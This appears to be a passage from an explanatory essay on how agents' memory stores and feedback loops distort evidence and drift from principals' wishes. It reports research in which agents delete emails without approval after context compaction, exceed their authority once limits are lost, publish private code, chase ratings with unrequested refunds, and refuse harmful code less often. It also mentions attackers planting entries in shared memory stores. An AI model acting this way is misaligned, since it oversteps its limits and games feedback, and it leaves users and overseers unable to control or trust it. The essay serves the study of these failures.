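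These results seem to conflict with the experiment on invented companies, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store. The results probably differ because the models saw different information. A correction that contradicts earlier information gives a model a reason for doubt, but when nine of ten records in a store agree on a false number, the model has reason to believe it. A more capable model can make better use of signs of error only when its context contains them.

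Fan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the conversations designed to mislead. With the full conversation in context, Qwen gave the planned wrong answer 65.5% of the time and DeepSeek 64.0%. With a memory system that marked which facts had replaced others, the rate fell to 49.1% for DeepSeek but was still 64.3% for Qwen. This suggests that a stronger model benefits more from being told which records are out of date. The improvement may not be as large on other tasks, because the same team designed the memory system and the test.

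Agents also maintain the stores they read, and larger models seem to have less of an advantage at this task. *DyadMem* (2026) reports tests of 20 models on conversations with users. When given the correct memories, the models answered between 79% and 96% of the questions correctly. But larger models were not consistently better at updating a store, and about 80% of the models' deletions were wrong.

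## Decisions that determine which evidence is recorded

A store of records can mislead agents even if every record is accurate, because agents' decisions affect which events happen and can be recorded. When the purchasing agent moves orders away from the supplier with the 16% late rate, that supplier makes fewer deliveries, so there is less evidence that could correct the figure.

A running count would lower the recorded rate from 16% to 11% by the sixth week, but only if the supplier kept making 50 deliveries a week. If the purchasing agent orders just five a week after the first week, the rate will still be 14% (about 10.5 late deliveries out of 75). If it stops ordering, no new deliveries will be counted and the rate will stay at 16%, which makes that value performatively stable. An error in the supplier's favor would probably not last as long, because a supplier that looks better than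 it is gets more orders, and its late deliveries soon show up in the log.

### Two areas and one police officer

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how such software can misdirect patrols even when officers record crime accurately. In the paper's simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas, A or B, each day. The chance of visiting each area equals its share of all incidents recorded so far. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, and adds it to the records.

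Mathematicians call this an urn model. The urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. A ball is drawn at random, and the officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black. The ball then goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in with it.

Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of recorded incidents and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the true crime rates. The probability that the next incident in the records comes from A is

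$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

If the two rates are equal, they cancel out, and the probability is A's current share of the records. If A has 60 of the first 100 incidents, it will on average get 60% of the new ones, so its share has no tendency to move toward the correct 50%.

In the long run, A's share settles at a random value, so the officer never learns that the areas are the same. This value follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the two starting counts. If each area starts with one incident, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If A starts with 60 incidents and B with 40, A's final share averages 60% and usually lies between 50% and 70%.

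If area B has a higher crime rate than area A, its share of newly recorded incidents is always larger than its share of earlier ones, so its share of the records tends to keep rising. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually visits only B, although B has 52% of the crime.

A's share can take a very long time to fall, however. If the software never discards a record, $n_A$ grows roughly in proportion to $n_B^{10/11}$, so the number of incidents recorded in B would have to grow about 30-billion-fold for A's share to fall from a half to a tenth. The share falls much faster if the crime rates differ more or if old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending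 every patrol to the busier area, which should have received 57% of them.

### Evidence that does not depend on patrols

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the software gives a weight of $w_d$ to incidents that officers discover and $w_r = 1 - w_d$ to incidents that residents report, and that residents report crimes at the true rates. If $x$ is B's long-run share of patrols, then

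$$x = \frac{\lambda_B\,(w_d\,x + w_r)}{w_d\,[(1-x)\lambda_A + x\lambda_B] + w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}$$

The numerator is the average weight of the records that B adds each day, and the denominator is the total for both areas. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the equation gives these results:

| Weight on incidents that officers discover | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
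| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 0% | 52% (the correct share) |

A small amount of independent evidence therefore prevents the extreme result, but some error remains as long as the areas' crime rates differ and the software uses officers' discoveries. The error is larger when the rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, B would get 73% of the patrols instead of the correct 67%. Real reports are also less reliable than the model assumes, because people in some areas report a smaller share of crimes than people in others.

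Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes the data and leaves the software alone. If the officer visits A on 90% of days, A will supply about 90% of the discoveries even when the crime rates are equal. The correction therefore randomly discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two areas' shares of patrols. For an incident to enter the records, the officer has to visit the area, find a crime and keep the record, so new records arrive in the ratio

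$$p_A\,\lambda_A\,p_B \;:\; p_B\,\lambda_B\,p_A \;=\; \lambda_A : \lambda_B$$

The patrol shares cancel out, and the records gradually come to reflect the true crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give more weight to people who were less likely to be sampled. Residents' reports don't need thinning, since patrols did not produce them.

In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing system, the uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs and did not approach the true rates. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the true rates. The correction only works while each area has some chance of a visit. It would not help a purchasing agent that never orders from "unreliable" suppliers, because there would be no deliveries from them to reweight.

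### Simulations of recommender systems

Online shops and streaming services use recommender systems to suggest items to each person, and these systems learn from what people choose. People rarely choose items they have never seen, so the lack of a purchase is weak evidence that someone dislikes a product. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), calls the resulting distortion "exposure bias".

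*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) reports a simulation of 100 users with fixed preferences, which made it possible to calculate how useful each item was to each user. It compares four common types of recommender with one that made random suggestions and an ideal one based on the users' true preferences. When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar, but this effect soon faded. When they were retrained after every round, all four common types made users' choices more similar than the ideal recommender did, and the similarity kept growing without a matching gain in usefulness.

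Users who lost more, compared with what the ideal recommender would have given them, were also generally those whose choices had moved closer to a similar user's. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the data to offset the recommender's influence, much as Ensign and colleagues did for patrols. The weighting could both make the recommender more useful and make users' choices less similar.

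*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation that started with a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked from their lists, and the software added the picks to the data with estimated ratings. With all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the lists covered less of the catalog.

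Women made up 28% of the users and had given 25% of the ratings. Their recorded tastes moved further than men's did, and toward the average of all users, which mainly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the records of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The simulated users could choose only from the recommended films, which probably makes the effect stronger than on a real website, where people also find films in other ways.

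Two newer simulations let users make some choices without the recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated two years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. An adoption rate between 0 and 1 set the probability that each purchase came from the recommender's list. The paper measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and close to 1 when nearly all go to one product.

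With most recommenders, a higher adoption rate made each customer's purchases more diverse but all customers' combined purchases less diverse. With the recommender LightGCN, the average individual Gini coefficient, which is lower when purchases are more diverse, fell by about 11% between no adoption and full adoption, while the collective one rose by up to 28%. The most accurate recommender, NeuMF, was an exception. It made individual purchases much more diverse, and at full adoption collective diversity was about the same as without recommendations.

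*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) gives an example in which each person's purchases become more diverse while the group's become less diverse. Four people each buy a different product, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to buy A and B instead, each person buys two products instead of one, but the group buys only two different products instead of four.

The same research group revised its view in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which adds data on music listening and follows each simulation month by month. Simulations with more adoption still usually ended with higher individual diversity. But at any given adoption rate, individual diversity fell over time with every recommender, so the paper calls the apparent gain illusory.

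That conclusion seems too strong. Individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The simulated users may have narrowed their own choices, since 40% of the items they considered without the recommender came from their most frequent past choices. The collective effect also depended on the data. Full adoption of one recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient for Amazon purchases from 0.71 to 0.95, but the changes for music were small.

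### What happened with real users

Field experiments, which randomly assign real users to different recommendations, have also produced conflicting results. When Lee and Hosanagar tested recommendations at an online retailer, individual diversity stayed the same or rose while overall diversity fell, as in the 2025 simulation. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another experiment in which recommendations led people to view a wider range of products but did not significantly change the range they bought.

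An experiment on Spotify found the opposite of Lee and Hosanagar's result. It covered about 900,000 users in 17 countries, according to Holtz's *Essays on the Design of Online Marketplaces and Platforms*. One group got podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while the other got podcasts popular with people of similar demographics. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports that personalization increased podcast streams by 29%, lowered the diversity of individual users' streams by 12% and raised the diversity of streams overall by 6%.

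The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Spotify compared personalized recommendations with lists of popular podcasts, which steer many people to the same items. Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of a recommender. The same recommender could increase overall diversity compared with a popularity list but reduce it compared with no recommendations.

Researchers agree more widely that recommendations change what people choose, and so what enters the data. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on MovieLens, recommending a film made people more likely to watch it than merely showing it to them did. But field experiments usually cover short periods, so the evidence on many rounds of learning still comes mainly from simulations.

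### Generated text in searchable collections

Agents write some of the texts they later choose from, so the collection changes with each round. A shop's recommender, by contrast, chooses among products that others have made.

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated ten rounds of this process. The simulation began with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four public question sets. Five language models answered every question, and the software added their answers to the collection. In later rounds, the models answered the same questions using documents retrieved from the enlarged collection.

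After ten rounds, human-written texts made up less than 10% of the top 50 search results. Much of this was due to volume, since the models added five texts per question in each round and the total of about 50 was enough to fill the list. But after the first round, when there were only five generated texts per question, most search methods already gave them the majority of the top five places.

The models' average accuracy hardly changed over the ten rounds, but their answers to individual questions became fixed. By the end, fewer than 1% of answers switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. The top five results almost always contained the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost never for questions they got wrong. Human-written documents with the right answer were still in the collection, but they had dropped too far in the ranking to correct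 the error. A company that tracked only average accuracy would not have noticed the answers becoming fixed.

The models in that study date from 2023, but Yu, Kim and Kim found a similar shift in search results with a newer model in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026). For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages and gradually added 20 articles that GPT-5-nano had written by combining material from those pages. By the end, the generated articles made up 67% of the documents and about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%.

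Accuracy probably held steady because 67% of the generated articles were correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. The generated articles drew on the original pages, not on each other, so the experiment does not show whether errors would build up over several rounds. Yu and colleagues also added articles with deliberate errors. A language model that ranked the results kept almost all of these out of the top ten, but a standard keyword search gave them 19% of those places.

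*Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) tested whether checking answers before storing them helps. A small model answered questions from four datasets, and its answers were added to the collection it searched. The table shows averages over the datasets. Coverage is the share of questions for which the search found a similar enough text, and the citation score combines how many of the model's citations were right with how many of the right sources it cited.

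| What the system stored | Coverage | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 20% | 58% |
| Answers that passed checks on support, citations and novelty | 41% | 33% |
| All answers | 71% | 17% |

The checks prevented only part of the fall in citation quality. Chinthala did not measure whether the answers were correct. The gain in coverage is also weak evidence of usefulness, because a text written to answer one question will resemble other questions on the same subject whether or not it is true.

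Generated documents can be worth adding on purpose. Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, used language models to write relevant documents that were easier to retrieve than the existing ones. Such documents would help an organization whose manuals use different words from its staff's questions, provided they are accurate.

The search tool can also become part of the loop. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* finds that retrievers trained on generated text develop a pronounced bias toward it. An organization that periodically retrains its retriever on a collection full of agents' reports might therefore make those reports rank even higher in search results.

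### What applies to agents' stores

These models and simulations show how selective evidence can mislead, but not how often it misleads agents in real companies. The urn model applies most directly if software ranks records by how often agents have retrieved them. Each retrieval then acts like another ball added to the urn, and a record can stay at the top because agents happened to use it early. Deleting unused records, as GitHub does after 28 days, could have a similar effect, because it can remove a useful note that no agent happened to need in that time and keep a mediocre one that agents kept retrieving.

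Agents can also receive feedback on only some of their decisions. If Microsoft's security triage agent mistakes a harmless email for an attack, an analyst will probably check the email and correct the verdict. If it closes a warning about a real attack as a false alarm, analysts have less reason to look. Their corrections may then consist mainly of cases where the agent was too cautious, and lessons from those cases would encourage it to close more warnings.

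Precedents can multiply without anyone testing them. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a refund, and later agents retrieve this decision and refuse nine similar requests. The log now contains ten consistent decisions that look like an established policy, but the last nine all rest on the first. Because the agents refused every request, the log can't show what would have happened if they had approved one.

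Unlike the urn, agents' stores can hold more than a count. The policing model records how many crimes the officer found but not how many visits it took to find them. A delivery log contains both the late deliveries and the total, so an agent can compare rates and won't judge a supplier worse just because it delivers more often. Comparing rates removes the error that comes from comparing counts, but it does not produce new evidence about a supplier that no longer gets orders.

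Agents can also read why evidence is missing, if the reason was recorded. An agent could take "No late deliveries since March" as an improvement, but from "No orders since March because of a poor rating" it can tell that the rating is untested. This only works if summaries keep the reason, and the agent still lacks the missing evidence.

An organization can get that evidence by running a test, such as a trial order from the rejected supplier, whereas the officer in the urn model can only follow the rule. But a small trial would provide little evidence in this case. In 50 deliveries, a supplier with a 10% late rate would be late about five times and one with a 16% rate about eight times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the usual statistical standards, the manufacturer would need about 260 deliveries to have a good chance of showing that 16% is too high.

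## How records move agents away from what principals want

Suppose the manufacturer pays for enough trial orders to correct the supplier's recorded late rate. The purchasing agent then has the right facts, but it can still buy in ways the company doesn't want. In March, when cash was short, the purchasing director told it to take the cheapest offer. The agent reads an accurate record of that instruction and is still following it in October, when the company would rather pay more for parts that last.

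*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "goal drift" for behavior that moves away from an agent's original instructions because of biases that build up in its memory. The October orders show that an agent can also go wrong by following an instruction after the reason for it has gone. In both cases, the agent's behavior no longer matches what its principal, the person or organization it works for, wants. A delivery log can settle a question about a late rate, but someone has to ask the director to find out what the director wants.

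### Constraints lost when context is compressed

When a long task fills the context, the software often has a model summarize everything so far and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how compaction affects "side constraints", a user's standing instructions about how to carry out a task. They asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user sent a message such as "continue".

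The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the constraint. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the constraint right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as drop the constraint. In one session, the model turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

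A summary can omit a user's constraint and still be correct about everything else, including which emails the agent has read and what remains to be done. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains why rules are especially easy to lose. An agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but a rule that the user stated only in conversation is lost once a summary omits it.

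Compaction can lead agents to exceed their authority when it removes the limits on that authority, but shortening the context alone doesn't have this effect. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents had a legitimate task and an opportunity to exceed their authority. They never did so with the full context or with a compacted version that kept the limits. When compaction removed the limits, they exceeded their authority in 87% of cases, which shows that they seldom worked out the limits for themselves.

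Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long sessions, and the summarizing methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 7% to 98%, depending on the type of session. The ordinary chat sessions were unusually hard because the researchers had made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, but the methods also lost most constraints in research sessions that weren't assembled this way. No method kept more than 29% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

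Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarization. With one summarizing method, labeling constraints as important raised the share kept from 24% to 38%. Repeating a constraint also helped, though the benefit leveled off after about 30 repetitions. A small model that copied constraints into a separate list captured over 90% of them, so most were identifiable in the text. Summarizing prompts tend to cover goals, progress and next steps, but not constraints such as "don't act until I tell you to."

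### Preferences that harden and spread

A preference can stay in the record through every rewrite and still change in strength. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". An agent shortens it to "likes spicy food", a later rewrite produces "loves very spicy food", and the user gets a recommendation for ghost pepper wings. The example is invented, but the same thing could easily happen in purchasing. If the director writes "local suppliers, all else being equal", an agent may shorten this to "prefers local suppliers" and another may turn it into the rule "Use local suppliers". The purchasing agent would then pay 15% more for local parts, even though the director preferred local suppliers only when all else was equal.

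Such a change is hard to detect automatically. Lam and colleagues propose measuring drift by comparing the embedding of the current memory with that of the original records, but embeddings mainly reflect a text's topic, and every version of the director's remark is about local suppliers.

Agents can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 105 invented professional tasks in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In each task, an agent had to call a software tool and choose its settings. The agent's memory contained five or six short episodes from the user's private life, all showing the same trait, which was impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. For example, a user who skims novels needs to merge a large product catalog. The reading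 habit is irrelevant to the task, but an agent that remembers it may choose "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive".

To separate the effect of the trait from the effect of having any memories at all, the researchers also ran each task with no memories and with neutral ones. The neutral memories were everyday episodes of similar length and detail that showed none of the traits. Let $P^*$ be the settings that matter for the task, and let $D_c$ be those that change from the agent's choice without memory to a worse value under condition $c$. The condition is either biased memories ($b$) or neutral ones ($n$). The degradation rate $r_c$ and the excess degradation $\Delta$ are

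$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n$$

If a tool has four important settings, and biased memories worsen two of them while neutral memories worsen none, then $\Delta = 0.5$. Dabas and colleagues averaged the rates over five trials of each task.

With neutral memories, the eight models worsened between 5% and 12% of the important settings. With biased memories, they worsened between 38% and 83%, an increase of 33 to 78 percentage points. The effect persisted when the researchers passed the memories through three widely used memory systems, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem, instead of putting them directly in the prompt. These systems often removed the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive, so an agent that retrieves "prefers quick checks" can't tell that the user was talking about novels.

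These rates show how badly agents can go wrong on tasks designed to cause drift. A model rewrote each task up to four times to maximize drift in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective version, so the rates don't measure how often agents normally go wrong. When the researchers gave each task biased memories written for a different task, the excess fell from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. Much of the effect on GPT-5.4 therefore depended on memories tailored to the task, but 18 points is still considerable for facts about someone's private life.

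Dabas and colleagues also examined the activations of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Biased memories shifted these activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to favor speed or low cost in every decision. The researchers then shifted the activations the opposite way in 66 cases where memories had changed a setting, and the correct value returned in 49. The model seems to have treated a description of the user partly as an instruction from the user.

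Some real tools have settings that make this mistake more likely. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10% as vulnerable. The researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and three of 50 others, using copies of the tools' descriptions. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to publish a private code project that contained code subject to health privacy law.

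The same problem of scope arises between people. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a user who rejects a travel itinerary. The lesson might apply to that trip, that user, a group of similar users or everyone. If an agent chooses too broad a scope, one person's taste affects the service other people get.

### Exceptions that become precedents

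Suppose a flood damages a supplier's factory in February, and the finance director agrees to pay its invoices after ten days instead of the usual 60. An agent records "Supplier requested early payment; approved". When another supplier asks for early payment in June, the agent retrieves the February decision and approves the request. As with the refused refunds, repeated decisions can look like a policy, although here the first decision was right and every record is accurate.

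Several companies propose giving agents more records of this kind. They would store "decision traces", which record what someone decided and why, in a "context graph" that links each trace to the customers, products and systems involved. Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, an analyst's reply to these proposals, describes how the venture capital firm Foundation Capital promoted the idea in December 2025. Foundation Capital argued that the reasons for decisions are scattered across Slack threads, calls and people's heads, and that systems for recording them would become the next trillion-dollar platforms.

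The case for decision traces is good. Forrester's analyst agrees that companies have long kept lists of their systems without recording why they postponed a migration or ended up with three customer databases. Those reasons were lost when the people who knew them left. An agent with access to decision traces could find out how the company handled a similar case before. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, already offers a related product, a context graph meant to give agents access to a company's business terms, rules and policies (Lagonsin, 2026, *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data*).

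But a past decision is a good guide only if its reasons apply to the new case. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), a proposal for using precedents in human and AI decisions, checks this in a separate step after retrieval. A past case counts as a precedent if its circumstances are substantially similar, but not if a critical aspect differs. Similarity search alone can't make that distinction. It would match the February and June requests because both are about early payment, and the flood would hardly affect the score.

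*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests for a similar failure with pairs of tasks. In one type of pair, an agent first meets a harmful procedure under an ordinary label such as "monitoring" or "setup", then later gets a harmless task with the same label. It fails if it has learned to associate the label with the harmful procedure and uses that procedure in the harmless task.

Forrester's analyst warns that agents will learn from outdated precedents unless each trace shows who made the decision, under what authority and whether it still holds. Even a well-kept store will have gaps, because people often settle credit overrides, supplier substitutions and pricing exceptions in phone calls or hallway conversations. The finance director may have mentioned the flood only on the phone. Refusals may also leave fewer traces than approvals, which lead to payments. If nine suppliers were refused early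 payment by phone and a tenth was granted it, the agent might find only the tenth case.

### Learning from ratings

Many agents store past actions together with a sign of success, such as a customer's rating or a closed ticket. These signs are proxies that are easy to measure but only loosely tied to what the principal wants. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents learn from such signs in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote a history of past actions and feedback and gave it to seven models with a new request.

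Without the histories, none of the models gave a response that the judges considered unsafe. With them, the models gave unsafe responses in 72% of cases on average, usually by repeating whatever had earned good feedback, at the expense of the user or the company. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. When the prompt described the memories as references and told the agent to decide independently, the average fell to 51%.

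Shao and colleagues designed the histories to make bad shortcuts look successful, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary records. They also simulated a customer service agent that built up its own history over 100 rounds, and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The timing is uncertain because they tested one model on ten requests at a time, but a single accurate record plausibly led to a lasting change in the agent's behavior.

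An agent's records can move it away from what its principals want even when nobody attacks it or gives it a bad task. *TAME* (2026) points out that harmless tasks also have shortcuts that score well but are unreliable or unsafe, and that a store that keeps whatever succeeds will gradually fill with these shortcuts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) and *ANCHOR* (2026) have since included tests for this problem in their agent evaluations.

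Records of past successes may also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent write strategies based on three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The study compared the strategies with an empty memory, so it can't establish whether their content mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect. Neutral memories like those in the study of tool settings would have helped answer this.

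### What a manager's approval shows

Managers may not notice when an agent stops doing what they want, because they increasingly learn what agents are doing from summaries that agents write. They then base their next instructions on those summaries. Suppose a purchasing director remarks that the company should use local suppliers, all else being equal, and the remark is recorded without that condition. The director later reads in a weekly brief that the company is "continuing its local-supplier policy", assumes that a colleague introduced the policy, and replies, "Fine, carry on." The records now contain an explicit approval from a person with authority, so later agents have good reason to follow the policy.

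Approval is evidence that an agent's conduct matches its principal's intentions only if the principal would have been less likely to approve a mismatch. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{mismatch}\mid\text{approval})} = \frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{mismatch})} \times \frac{P(\text{match})}{P(\text{mismatch})}$$

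Suppose there is an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the agent is buying as the director intends. A director who reads the actual orders might approve 95% of the time when the agent is buying as intended and 19% of the time when it isn't. Approval then multiplies the odds by five, to 20 to 1, and raises the probability to about 95%. If the director reads only a summary that looks the same in both cases, the approval rate is 95% either way, so approval adds no information and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

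In the inbox experiment, a user who typed "continue" would have meant that the agent should continue making suggestions, but after compaction the agent treated the word as permission to proceed with deletions. Users may not get a chance to correct such a misunderstanding. Dabas and colleagues note that tool calls usually run without anyone inspecting each setting, and the models in their tests rarely asked for clarification even when they could.

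The users in these experiments were scripts, so the results don't show how often real managers approve conduct they would reject if they saw it directly. A manager who also talks to suppliers and visits the warehouse will catch some of this conduct. The risk is greatest for managers who rely only on the agents' reports.

### Drift or learning?

Departing from the original instructions is not always a fault, because principals change their minds and often discover what they want only when they see an agent do something else. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tested how well agents apply earlier corrections and lessons from failed tool calls to new cases, using 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. The agent met 10% of the requirements without memory, 55% when the software retrieved passages from old logs, and 95% when a model had first turned the corrections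 and failures into short rules that state when they apply.

The same team built the system and the test, but the gain is too large to dismiss. The tests also show how easily an agent can apply its memory too broadly. With each of the four simpler designs, the agent failed at least one scenario that it passed without memory. In one scenario, it scored 100% without memory and zero with three of the four designs.

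Vahdat and Vaezipoor also found that adding a one-sentence reason to each rule didn't improve compliance and sometimes reduced it slightly, because the agent considered the reason and occasionally overrode the rule. They recommend leaving reasons out, which makes sense when the rule is right. But without the reason, the purchasing agent wouldn't know that "take the cheapest offer" was advice for a month when cash was short.

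Feedback after an agent acts helps it keep up with real changes in what users want. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), users' preferences changed partway through the test. Agents that only asked questions before acting adapted poorly, perhaps because an agent doesn't ask when it is confident of the answer. Agents that received corrections after acting recovered to 67.9% success in one set of tasks, close to the 70.5% for agents that also asked questions first.

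Distinguishing drift from a legitimate update is an open problem, according to Lam and colleagues. A filter that rejects anything that contradicts stored records would prevent a mistaken change to a customer's address, but it would also reject the new address when the customer moves.

A reasonable test is whether the principal would endorse the change if shown the original messages, decisions and results rather than an agent's summary of them. The table applies this test to some of the examples above.

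| What the agent now does | Evidence to show the principal | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes emails without asking | The message "don't act until I tell you to" | No |
| Pays 15% more for local parts | The remark "local suppliers, all else being equal" | No |
| Pays any supplier early on request | One early payment, made after a flood | Only for suppliers in similar trouble |
| Offers refunds that nobody requested | The high ratings and the cost of the refunds | Customers might approve, but the company wouldn't |
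| Checks access policies before network settings | An analyst's repeated corrections | Yes |

The refund case shows that the answer can depend on who the principal is. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system records who gave each correction so that it can handle disagreements between users. It follows the current user's own rule if there is one, and otherwise the majority's. If there is no majority, it applies neither side's rule. This works for the format of a report, but a majority of customers can't authorize refunds on the company's behalf.

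The comparison also has to use the original evidence rather than last week's record, because the director might accept "prefers local suppliers" as a fair version of the remark, and later accept "Use local suppliers" as a fair version of that. Nobody can ask a director about every record, so a company would have to choose a sample, perhaps starting with the rules that affect the most money. It would also need to have kept the March message.

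## When many agents share the same records

Suppose the manufacturer shares its supplier summary with agents in quality control, finance, logistics and production planning as well as purchasing. If the summarizing agent misreads three rescheduled deliveries as late, purchasing moves orders away, quality control adds inspections, finance holds back a prepayment, logistics books a backup carrier and planning increases the stock of spare parts. All five decisions are wrong, and each leaves its own record.

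Sharing records also spreads corrections, since all five agents can read a corrected summary the next day. But the records they wrote from the old summary remain in five departments' files. The employee who corrected the summary may not know about some of those files or be allowed to edit them.

### A shared store without a correction process

In August 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, a memory store that a team's agents share. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes four kinds of stored material: facts and decisions from past conversations, procedures from finished work, wiki pages that software makes from documents, and an index of the team's code. New material stays private until someone shares it, and access can depend on a person's role or on the particular agent.

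These controls determine who can read a record, but not what happens when it is wrong. Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about correcting or retiring a fact that other agents have already used, or about resolving a conflict between two agents' memories. Software practitioners asked about both within hours of the launch. One asked whose memory would take precedence if two colleagues' agents had written contradictory facts about the same code. Tencent may have a process it hasn't described, and the gap in its documentation isn't evidence of a failure in use.

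*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that errors can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the store. Attackers can also plant entries in shared stores, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

### Five reports from one source

Suppose one in five of the manufacturer's suppliers is unreliable. The weekly summary flags 60% of the unreliable suppliers and 20% of the reliable ones, so a flag is three times as likely if the supplier is unreliable. Before reading anything, a manager should put the odds that a particular supplier is unreliable at 1 to 4. A flag raises them to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%.

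Five agents now report that this supplier is unreliable. If each had examined separate evidence as good as the summary, each report would multiply the odds by three:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{4}$$

The probability would then be 98%. But all five agents took the rating from the same summary and checked nothing else. They would have written the same reports about any supplier the summary flagged, even a reliable one, so their reports add no evidence to the summary and the probability is still 43%. A manager who counted each report as separate evidence would be almost certain that the supplier is unreliable, when it is probably reliable.

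Agents often do a little checking of their own, which puts their reports somewhere between copies and independent evidence. Let $k$ be the number of reports and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The number of independent reports that would provide as much information is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that this formula is exact if the errors are normally distributed, equally large on average and equally correlated. Five reports are worth five independent ones if $\rho = 0$, about 1.7 if $\rho = 0.5$, and one if $\rho = 1$. As $k$ grows, the value approaches $1/\rho$, so if $\rho = 0.5$, even a thousand reports are worth less than two independent ones.

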